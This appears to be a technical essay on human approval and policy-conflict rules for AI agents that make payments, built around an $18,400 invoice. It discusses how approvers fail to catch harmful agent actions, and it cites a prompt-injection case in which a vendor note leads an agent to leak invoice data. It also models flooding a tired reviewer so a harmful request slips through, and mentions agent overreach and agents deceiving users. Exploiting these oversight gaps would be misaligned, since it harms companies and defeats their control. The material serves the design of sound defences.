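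EffectMatch also compares the results with what the person approved. In the same example, an automatic rule inside the database adds a notification when the invoice changes. The system holds both changes in a reversible transaction, finds the extra one and undoes both. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this on twelve business tasks, running each of 39 combinations of task and fault three times. The system rejected every wrong result without blocking any correct run. They had written the approved results by hand, which a company would find laborious. The method also can't reverse a payment that has already reached an outside bank. It can only stop later steps.

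*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that attaches human approval to a task. Before an important action, AZOWL is designed to check what the person approved and whether the program doing the work still holds the task's lease, a claim that expires. In tests from November 2026, a delivery address or the person assigned to a ticket changed after approval. AZOWL made no changes in either case, and its gate asked for a new approval when the address changed. An application built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, also made no changes. Hong ran each case once per system, for a total of 28 runs, and every protected write went to a simulated service. The results show that the checks worked in those cases and developers can add equivalent ones to an existing framework.

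### Retrying without paying twice

The hardest failure to handle is a connection that breaks after the gateway has sent an approved payment but before the bank's reply arrives, because the gateway can't determine whether the bank paid. Resending the payment may pay the supplier twice, and not resending it may leave a critical supplier unpaid.

The usual solution is to give the payment an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. The payment system stores the identifier and, if it arrives again, returns the original result without making another payment. The gateway should create the identifier from the approval, because an agent might invent a new one when it retries. EffectMatch adds a second protection by marking the approval as used just before it sends the request, so if the software then crashes and restarts, it can't use the approval again.

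Hong simulated this failure by stopping the program after a service had accepted a change but before the confirmation arrived. Neither AZOWL nor the LangGraph application made the change a second time. Both recovered the original receipt with one query when the service could look up the identifier, and otherwise stopped and left the matter to a person.

An identifier doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent later proposes the same invoice as a new payment, with a new approval. The payment system should therefore also check whether INV-7718 has already been paid.

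### Approving the $18,400 payment

The payment triggers Rule A because it exceeds $10,000, so the gateway holds it and finds the budget owner in the company's records. Rule C separately forbids payments to bank details that changed in the last 30 days. A company that applied prohibitions first would refuse the call without asking anyone. Here, because Rule B calls for payment the same day, the company asks the budget owner about the cost while the supplier-records team investigates the account. The budget owner should see something like this:

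```
PAYMENT APPROVAL                          Please answer by 15:00

For example, an agent might request a person's approval to pay $18,400.00 to Brennan Castings (SUP-2041) at account ACCT-5530. The request includes a warning that this account replaced ACCT-2216 six days ago and that nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier. The payment is for invoice INV-7718, which has been matched to order PO-3392. The order total is also $18,400.00, and the goods have arrived. The plant maintenance budget has $61,200 remaining before this payment. If the payment needs to be reversed, the bank may be unable to recover the money.

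For example, an accounts-payable agent instructed by R. Osei to "Settle today's invoices" starts a payment of more than $10,000, which requires approval from the budget's owner. The approval request shows the owner why they received it, who instructed the agent and what the instruction was. It also shows that the payment is blocked because company rules forbid payments to recently changed accounts, and that the owner's approval does not lift this block.

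An approval covers this payment only and expires at 17:00.

[Approve]   [Reject and give a reason]   [Ask a question]
```

The gateway takes the payment details from the held call and the rest from company records. AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, and Bernstein's *Approval cards*, documentation for a system that runs agents, includes it alongside the impact and instructions for undoing the action. For this payment, the reasoning should appear on a second screen, labeled as the agent's own statement because a doctored invoice could have influenced it, though a busy budget owner might not notice the label.

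Suppose the budget owner approves at 14:10. Rule A is now satisfied, but the gateway still holds the payment because of Rule C. The supplier-records team calls the supplier on a number that was in the records before the change, not one from the invoice. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the team restores the old one, ACCT-2216. A payment to that account has a different hash from the approved payment, so it needs a new approval even though the amount and invoice are the same.

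Even if the supplier confirms the new account, Rule C as written forbids the payment for another 24 days. Whether the confirmation can lift that ban depends on how the company resolves conflicts between its rules. If the decision point returns "allow" before 17:00, the gateway repeats its checks, marks the approval as used and sends the payment once. Otherwise the approval expires, and the budget owner has to decide again.

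In every case the company records who decided, when and why, along with the version of each rule and any reply from the payment system. It should also keep the approval text. Bernstein stores a hash of the whole card, so an investigator can prove whether the budget owner saw the warning about the account.

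## How well human approvers catch bad actions

A stored copy of the approval text can prove that the budget owner's screen displayed the warning about the supplier's new account, but not that the budget owner read it. How well an approver does the job depends on both the share of harmful requests they reject (the catch rate) and the share of legitimate requests they approve. Someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but halt the company's work.

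Companies can easily read the overall approval rate from their logs, but it doesn't measure how well approvers tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If 2 requests in 100 are harmful, an approver who rejects exactly those two has a 98% approval rate, and so does one who rejects two at random.

### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate is unsurprising because most prompts concern routine commands, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that many people click without reading. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of individual requests. Inattention may explain this gap, but users may also reject a plan simply to get a different design.

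Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

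Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure how often people catch dangerous commands, because usage figures don't show how many requests were harmful. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews the agent's calls, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

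The check blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved. Testers rejected only six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943.

The testers may have been less careful than people at work. They used a test environment, had no code of their own to lose, and could reasonably assume that a paid study wouldn't involve destroying anything. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

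In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic called switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

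### Overreach in an ordinary day

In August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who don't work in software. The preregistered experiment had 113 participants after exclusions. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were required by the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

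Participants in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model decides first | Participant's own rules |
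|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests shown per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants with their own rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of participants who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of participants with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most of the required actions still went ahead.

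The rules were weak because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting any required one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

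Yan did not collect this group's reasons for approving so much when asked, but they may have felt that they had already taken precautions. They saw only the actions that their own rules had referred to them, so the approval rates in the table cover different sets of requests. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among the 94 people assigned at random.

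Some overreaching actions are harmless. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group approved 66 of 204 overreaching requests, or 32%. The 40% figure therefore includes personal preferences as well as mistakes. Personal preference matters less for a budget owner, because the company's rules determine which payments are acceptable.

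Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control. A company that surveys its approvers about how much control they feel could therefore miss a large difference in what they catch.

### What the approval screen shows

An approver may also lack the information needed to recognise a harmful request. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request does not indicate what the file contains.

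Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
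| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen combined the relevant steps in one statement saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the recorded events, but the reviewer still had to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

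Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them around the consequence, as the fourth screen did, may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. In an adjusted analysis that was not preregistered, people with the fourth screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests on each.

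The better screens also led people to reject more legitimate requests, a drawback that grows when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 requests are harmful, and its approvers perform like these volunteers. Replacing the short description with the fourth screen would stop about six more harmful requests and reject about 57 more legitimate ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for large payments, because an employee can resubmit a rejected payment but the company may never recover a fraudulent one. It would not be worthwhile for routine changes that are easy to undo.

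The accuracy of the statement on the fourth screen depends on the monitor that produces it. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and had too little evidence to classify six. They also had it block actions without human approval. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, this reduced the number of runs in which harmful actions went through from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate runs the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and having people judge the cases where it lacks evidence.

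Poor approval screens also contribute to damage outside the laboratory. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

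These reports can't provide a catch rate, because they leave out the harmful commands that people rejected. They do show that reading a request carefully is sometimes not enough. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a staged copy of the files, so that the user reviews the actual changes before they become permanent. Agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staged copy, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user and the agents succeeded just as often.

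A company could handle an agent's edits to supplier records this way, but not its payments, which can't be undone. Reading a file can't be undone either, so Zhong and colleagues' system requires human approval before an agent opens a sensitive one.

A compromised agent can also mislead the person directly. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found them widely susceptible to deception by an agent they were using. It recommends easy ways to verify a claim and warnings that interrupt the person's work. On the $18,400 payment screen, the gateway could show the supplier's old telephone number, from the company's records, beside the warning about the new account.

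### Whether approval becomes a habit

People who approve hundreds of good requests may stop looking for bad ones. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in public software projects. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by AI agents. The data covered about seven months of 2025 and included 11,429 of their reviews.

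Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

Better code could explain some or all of this. The agents' developers updated them during the period, and reviewers who see fewer faults should approve more often. Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation, but several of their arguments fit both explanations. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written code rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general, but the same pattern would appear if only the AI-written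 code had improved. Reviewers may also write fewer comments either because they are paying less attention or because they find less to criticise.

Yu and colleagues' best evidence is that a reviewer's number of past reviews predicted approval better than the date did. If updates to the agents had caused the rise in approval, it should have risen with the date even among people who had done few reviews. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions and so received better code, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. Fresh reviewers could provide one by grading a mix of early and late changes without knowing which were which.

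One recommendation is to rotate reviewers and have someone check long runs of approvals by one person. Such a run may mean that the reviewer has become less careful or that the agent's code has improved. If the code has improved, rotation has a drawback, because it replaces people who know the agent's work with people who don't. A second review of a sample of approvals helps in either case and would also show which explanation is right.

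Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference too small to be reliable.

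Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives companies little reason to expect much from training that only describes incidents, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

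Developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action with little scrutiny. This fits the results on approval screens, because a line-by-line comparison gives the person something specific to check. However, the developers' answers were all self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether anyone caught a harmful request.

### How more requests can reduce safety

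If attention runs out, a company can weaken its approval gate by sending too much to it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a simple model of this:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far, C is the person's capacity, and r is the probability of catching a harmful request. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every harmful request among the first 25. At the 45th request the probability is down to 60%, and from the 65th onward it stays at 20%.

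Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action's risk, and the simulation sent every action above a chosen score to the simulated reviewer. Sending few actions lets the automatic filter miss harmful ones. Sending many tires the reviewer, who then approves harmful ones. The safest setting in the simulation lay between these extremes:

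| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Harmful actions that got through at that share | Harmful actions that got through if everything was sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline in attention and isn't a finding about real people. The modeled reviewer also never recovers after a break. The percentages mean little because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous.

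Anthropic's experiment gives some support for the decline. Its testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the difference may come from who was in each group, since people who click quickly reach the 50th prompt sooner. A more serious problem is that the model assumes a perfect reviewer at the start, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, a problem that shorter queues would not have fixed.

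Yan's experiment produced no evidence that people pay closer attention when they see fewer requests. In the second group, the model removed eight harmless requests and passed on all seven overreaching ones, but participants blocked no more of the overreaching requests than people who saw all 18 requests. Sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to develop.

A filter that shortens an approver's queue increases the expected number of harmful requests caught only if the approver's catch rate rises enough to offset the harmful requests the filter lets through. Suppose an approver receives 200 requests, four of them harmful, and catches 40% of the harmful ones. The expected number of catches is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The company then adds a filter that forwards only 30 requests, including three of the harmful ones. If the shorter queue raises the catch rate to 80%, the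 expected number rises to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The company is better off even though one harmful request now goes through unreviewed.

The gain disappears if the catch rate doesn't rise above 53%, since 3 × 0.53 is about 1.6. It also disappears if the filter forwards only two of the harmful requests, since 2 × 0.8 is also 1.6. At the 5% and 17% catch rates of Anthropic's testers, the same filter would raise expected catches from 0.2 to 0.5, and about 3.5 of the four harmful actions would still take effect. A company should therefore measure the filter's misses and the approver's catch rate before it relies on the filter or the approver.

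An attacker could exploit a tired approver by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, where the reviewer had a capacity of 25, a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions for review. Under that policy, the hidden attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sent 26% of routine actions for review, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A supplier could try something similar by submitting dozens of small disputed invoices before a fraudulent one. The gateway can limit this by counting requests from each supplier and alerting someone when the number jumps.

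### Testing a company's own approvers

Most people in these studies were paid testers, volunteers, consumers or software developers, not managers approving business actions. Managers may do better because they know the suppliers and answer for the budget, or worse because each request interrupts other work. Responsibility alone doesn't guarantee careful review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

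A company can get more relevant evidence by measuring how people review its own agents' actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes that a bank record how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect. If the logs show that people accept almost everything by reflex, the bank could no longer classify the agent as working under human approval and would have to classify it as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval.

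The bank therefore has a reason to care whether approval works, but the measures from the logs are ambiguous. A long response time may mean that the approver read carefully or that the request sat unopened. In the public software projects, the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments. A low rejection rate may mean only that the agent makes few mistakes.

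Hsu and colleagues therefore add planted test cases. The bank occasionally inserts a proposal with a material error to see whether the approver notices, and the system blocks the proposal from taking effect. For the accounts-payable agent, a test case might be a payment whose account number doesn't match the supplier's record. If the budget owner approves it, the gateway discards it and records a miss.

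Reliably estimating how often an approver catches errors takes many test cases. If an approver catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. With 40 catches in 100 cases, it narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. Few managers approve enough payments to make 100 planted errors practical, so a company would usually have to combine results across a department. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error the company plants, and an approver who reliably spots wrong amounts may still miss a changed account.

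Punishing people for misses could make the results worse, because an approver who fears a bad score can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual. The company should therefore also track how many legitimate requests approvers reject. Hsu and colleagues ask for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet established which scores are adequate, or whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

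The company can still use the results to decide how much authority an approval carries. If budget owners miss most of the planted account changes, it shouldn't let their approval override Rule C, its ban on paying recently changed accounts.

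## How conflicting policies are resolved when an agent acts

By 14:10 the budget owner has approved the $18,400 payment. Rule B requires payment today, but Rule C still forbids it because of the new bank details. The company needs a combining rule, which turns several matching policies into one decision. Different combining rules give different answers for this payment, and there are some conflicts that no combining rule can resolve.

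### Kinds of conflict

Researchers developed much of the vocabulary for policy conflicts in the 1990s, when companies began to automate network management. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993) distinguishes policies that permit or forbid an action from policies that oblige someone to perform it. Several of its examples involve signing cheques, so they apply easily to an agent that makes payments.

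A permission can conflict with a prohibition, as when one policy permits the accounts supervisor to sign payment cheques and another forbids it. Neither policy specifies which should prevail, so an automated system could be unable to proceed.

**Obligation against prohibition.** One policy obliges the supervisor to sign every cheque the accounting manager has approved, and another forbids the supervisor to sign cheques. Moffett and Sloman consider this conflict less serious, because the access check blocks the signature and everyone knows what will happen. But the cheques still go unsigned, and at worst the organisation's work stops. Rules B and C conflict in this way. The reverse case, in which a manager has a power but has been told not to use it yet, is common and harmless.

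Two obligations can be incompatible, as when one manager must take a computer out of service for maintenance while another must schedule work to run on it. A payment agent would have the same problem if procurement required same-day payment and the treasury required every payment to wait for Friday's run.

Rules can conflict over a shared resource or role. The plant maintenance budget has $61,200 left, which covers either the $18,400 payment or a second payment of $50,000, but not both. Similarly, a company may reasonably let supervisors enter payments and let them sign cheques, but a supervisor who does both for the same payment defeats separation of duties.

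*A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) summarises a broader distinction that Emil Lupu and Morris Sloman drew in 1999. Modality conflicts, in which one rule permits or obliges an action and another forbids it, are visible in the form of the rules. Software can find the overlap by comparing who acts, what they do and what they do it to. It doesn't need to understand the policies, according to *Modality Conflicts*, a presentation slide from Imperial College London.

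Detecting application-specific conflicts requires knowledge of the business. For example, nothing in the form of a permission to submit an expense report and a permission to approve one suggests a conflict, so somebody has to add a rule that the same person can't have both. Imperial College London's *Meta-Policies* calls such a rule a policy about policies.

Rules B and C could conflict because one requires a payment and the other forbids it. They conflict in practice only when a critical supplier has recently changed its bank details. Damianou and colleagues call a conflict that depends on the state of the system "dynamic", and such conflicts are harder to find in advance.

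Moffett and Sloman also describe a conflict that software can't detect, which arises when two records represent the same real thing. If the supplier in the invoice example had two supplier numbers, the critical-supplier flag might be on one record and the changed bank details on the other. Comparing the rules would not reveal that both apply to the same company.

Combining rules help decide only whether an action may go ahead. For incompatible obligations, Moffett and Sloman propose keeping only one in force at a time. A backup security administrator, for example, has the same powers as the primary one but has a duty to use them only when the primary is away. For the shared budget, the decision point could reserve $18,400 as soon as it holds the first payment, so that it checks the second payment against what is left.

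### One payment under four combining rules

The standards organisation OASIS publishes XACML, a language for access-control policies. Its standard combining rules include the four below.

To run the invoice payment through them, the company has to restate its rules as permits and denials:

- Rule A permits a payment over $10,000 if the budget owner has approved it, and denies it otherwise.
- Rule B permits payments to critical suppliers.
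- Rule C denies payments to bank details that changed in the last 30 days.

This translation already loses the obligation in Rule B, which requires the company to pay, because a permit only allows payment. At 14:10 Rules A and B return "permit" and Rule C returns "deny".

| Combining rule | How it works | Result for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One denial is enough to deny | Deny |
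| Permit overrides | One permit is enough to permit | Permit |
| First applicable | The first policy on the list that applies decides | Permit in the order A, B, C; deny if C comes first |
| Only one applicable | The policy that applies decides, provided there is only one | Indeterminate, because three apply |

"Permit overrides" would be dangerous here because Rule B's permit would have overridden the other two rules' denials even before the budget owner answered, and the money would have gone to an unconfirmed account. It would also let any department that could write a permit cancel every other department's prohibitions.

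Under "first applicable", the result depends on the order of the rules as well as their content, so a new rule at the top of the list can change the result for payments its author never considered. "Only one applicable" treats any overlap between rules as an error. That could suit a company whose departments govern separate actions, but Rules A and B both apply to every large payment to a critical supplier, so the decision point would return "Indeterminate" for all of them. The gateway should keep a payment on hold when it receives that result.

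XACML also lets a company group policies into sets and choose a combining rule for each set. For example, procurement could use "first applicable" for its own rules, while the company uses "deny overrides" to combine the departments' results. If procurement ordered its rules badly, its own result could be wrong, but that result could not override a prohibition from the fraud team.

### Cedar's rule in AgentCore

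Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, has a gateway that checks tool calls against policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the decision rule, which for a request q amounts to:

$$\text{allow}(q) \iff \text{some permit matches } q \;\land\; \text{no forbid matches } q$$

If no policy matches, the system denies the action, so an agent can't use a new tool until someone writes a permit for it. The order of the policies makes no difference. A department can therefore add a prohibition and know that it will hold, without reading anyone else's rules. But any department can also stop work it knows nothing about.

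AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an accidental conflict. One policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers. Another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. A $50 refund for a gold customer matches both, so Cedar denies it, along with every other refund the first policy was meant to permit.

In Cedar, the company's rules might look like this invented set:

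```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__send_payment",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__send_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 10000 && !context.budget_owner_approved };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__send_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.days_since_bank_change < 30 };
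```

The first policy lets the agent use the payment tool, the second is Rule A, and the third is Rule C. Rule B is missing because Cedar cannot express a duty.

According to AWS, the gateway builds Cedar's request from the user's login token, the tool's name, the gateway's identifier and the call's arguments. None of these contains the approval or the age of the bank details, so the company would also need trusted software, not the agent, to add both to the request.

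### Approval as a third outcome

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the second policy above denies the payment before the budget owner answers. Unless the gateway treats this denial as a request for approval, the agent receives a refusal and the budget owner never hears of the payment.

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, instead make approval an outcome in its own right. In this design, from the company SuperAgentX AI, each policy statement has one of three effects: allow, deny or approve, where "approve" means that the action waits for a person. The software evaluates every statement that matches the request and ranks their effects:

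$$\text{Deny} > \text{Approve} > \text{Allow}$$

As in Cedar, a request that matches no rule is refused. If only Rules A and B applied to the payment, A would return "approve" and B "allow", and the payment would wait for the budget owner to approve it. Because Rule C also applies, the result is "deny".

Denial has to outrank approval because approvers answer different questions. If "approve" came first, the budget owner's agreement to the cost would also release the payment to an account that nobody had confirmed. But a gateway that acts only on the final "deny" would not request the budget owner's approval until the account problem was solved, which could be too late for same-day payment. The company in the example requests budget approval and account confirmation at the same time, so its gateway needs the list of matching policies as well as the decision. Raghav and colleagues' design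 can supply this list because every statement has an identifier that the software can return with the result.

If a gateway repeats its checks just before execution, as in the example, a simple version of Rule A would return "approve" again because the payment is still over $10,000, and the payment would never leave the queue. The rule therefore has to treat a valid approval for that exact payment as meeting its condition.

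### Priorities

Many systems also let policy authors give each rule a numerical priority. Raghav and colleagues are inconsistent about how priority is used. Their formal model compares priorities first, then breaks ties by the ranking of effects, then by how specific each policy is, and finally by its version. But their description of the policy language ranks the effects without mentioning priority.

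The difference could decide where the $18,400 goes. If procurement gives Rule B a priority of 90 and Rules A and C a priority of 50, Rule B wins under the formal model, and the agent may pay at once without approval or an account check. Under the other description, Rule C still blocks the payment. A company adopting such a design should test this case before relying on the claim that denials win.

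IBM's CUGA agent, described by Shlomov and colleagues, uses priority more narrowly. It checks for forbidden requests first, so blocking policies come before all other kinds. If a request resembles several blocking policies written in ordinary language, a language model picks the most appropriate one and gives a confidence score and a reason. When several approval policies match a tool, CUGA applies the one with the highest priority.

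Numeric priorities work well when one person assigns them all. Damianou and colleagues warn that the system can behave inconsistently when several people set priorities, as is normal in a large company. For example, procurement may consider 90 high, while the fraud team, which has never seen procurement's list, considers 50 high.

Moffett and Sloman describe a more robust arrangement with three fixed levels, based on US military security rules. A general refusal applies by default, explicit permissions override it, and mandatory prohibitions override those permissions. A company could let departments write permissions freely but allow only a few named owners to write mandatory prohibitions.

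### When two policies name different approvers

Suppose the treasury adds a rule that the treasurer must approve payments over $15,000. The $18,400 payment now needs approval from the budget owner under Rule A and from the treasurer under the new rule. Both rules require approval, so ranking deny, approve and allow does not resolve the conflict.

CUGA chooses the rule with the highest priority, which would send the payment to only one approver and leave the other rule unmet. Raghav and colleagues' tie-break, which selects the more specific policy, would have the same result if the software applied it here. They also collect the obligations attached to all matching policies, so a developer could preserve both approvals by recording each as an obligation.

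For payments, the safer method is to get every approval that any matching policy requires. The budget owner knows whether the goods arrived and the treasurer knows whether the company has the cash, so neither approval can replace the other. One rejection should stop the payment. XACML allows for this, and OASIS gives the example of a high-value transaction that needs approval from several people acting in different capacities.

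This method creates more approval requests, but the owners of two rules can agree that one person's approval satisfies both. For example, they might accept the finance director's approval if the director outranks both the budget owner and the treasurer on spending. They should record this agreement as a policy. The gateway also has to check each approver's identity as well as their role, because a budget owner standing in for the treasurer could otherwise give both approvals alone.

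### Whether a manager may override a prohibition

A manager who knows that the supplier's new account is genuine may want to release the payment, but under "deny overrides" an extra permit from that manager has no effect. Imperial College London's *Precedence*, another presentation slide, notes that this approach allows no positive exceptions to a prohibition, although it is needed for withdrawing someone's access.

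The slide's alternative, described there as possibly more intuitive, is to let more specific policies win. A permit for payments to SUP-2041 would then override the general ban in Rule C. But anyone who can write a narrow permit could then make exceptions, and a fraudster inside the company would need that kind of permit.

A company can allow exceptions without giving up "deny overrides" by writing them into the prohibition. Cedar has an `unless` clause for this, and Rule C could become:

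```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__send_payment",
  resource
)
when { context.days_since_bank_change < 30 }
unless { context.account_confirmed_with_supplier };
```

The fraud team, which owns Rule C in this example, then decides in advance what evidence lifts the ban and who may supply it. Here, the evidence would be confirmation from a member of the supplier-records team who has called the supplier and did not enter the change. The confirmation should apply to one account rather than to the supplier, since a fraudster might change the details again.

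A senior manager's authority does not replace that check. Some prohibitions, such as a legal ban on paying a sanctioned company, should have no exceptions because nobody in the organization has the authority to lift them.

### Resolving the invoice payment

The company adopts "any prohibition wins". With Rule A already satisfied, the result depends on the telephone call to the supplier:

| What the call establishes | Rule C as first written | Rule C with the exception |
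|---|---|---|
| The new account is genuine | Deny for another 24 days | Allow today, if the approval has not expired |
| The new account is fraudulent, and the team restores the old one | Deny for 30 days | Allow payment to the old account today, after a new approval |
| Nobody answers | Deny | Deny |

In the second row, restoring the old account is also a change to the bank details, so the original Rule C, read literally, would start a new 30-day ban on an account the company had used for years. The exception solves this too, provided the team confirms the old account during the same call.

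If nobody answers, the decision to deny the payment is clear and probably right, but the company still fails to pay a critical supplier on time. A "deny" entry in the log does not show that consequence, and the gateway notifies procurement that the payment is stuck only if someone has built that step.

A gateway is also badly placed to notice unmet duties, because it sees only the calls that an agent proposes. If the agent overlooked the invoice altogether, there would be no call to check and no denial to record. The company therefore needs a separate list of duties and deadlines, which software can compare with the payments actually made. For the $18,400 payment, that comparison could produce a report like this one:

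```
Payment:       INV-7718, $18,400, to ACCT-5530
Decision:      deny (any prohibition wins)
Forbidden by:  Rule C, owner: fraud team
Duty not met:  Rule B, owner: procurement, due today
Also matched:  Rule A, approved at 14:10
Same conflict: 4 earlier payments this quarter
```

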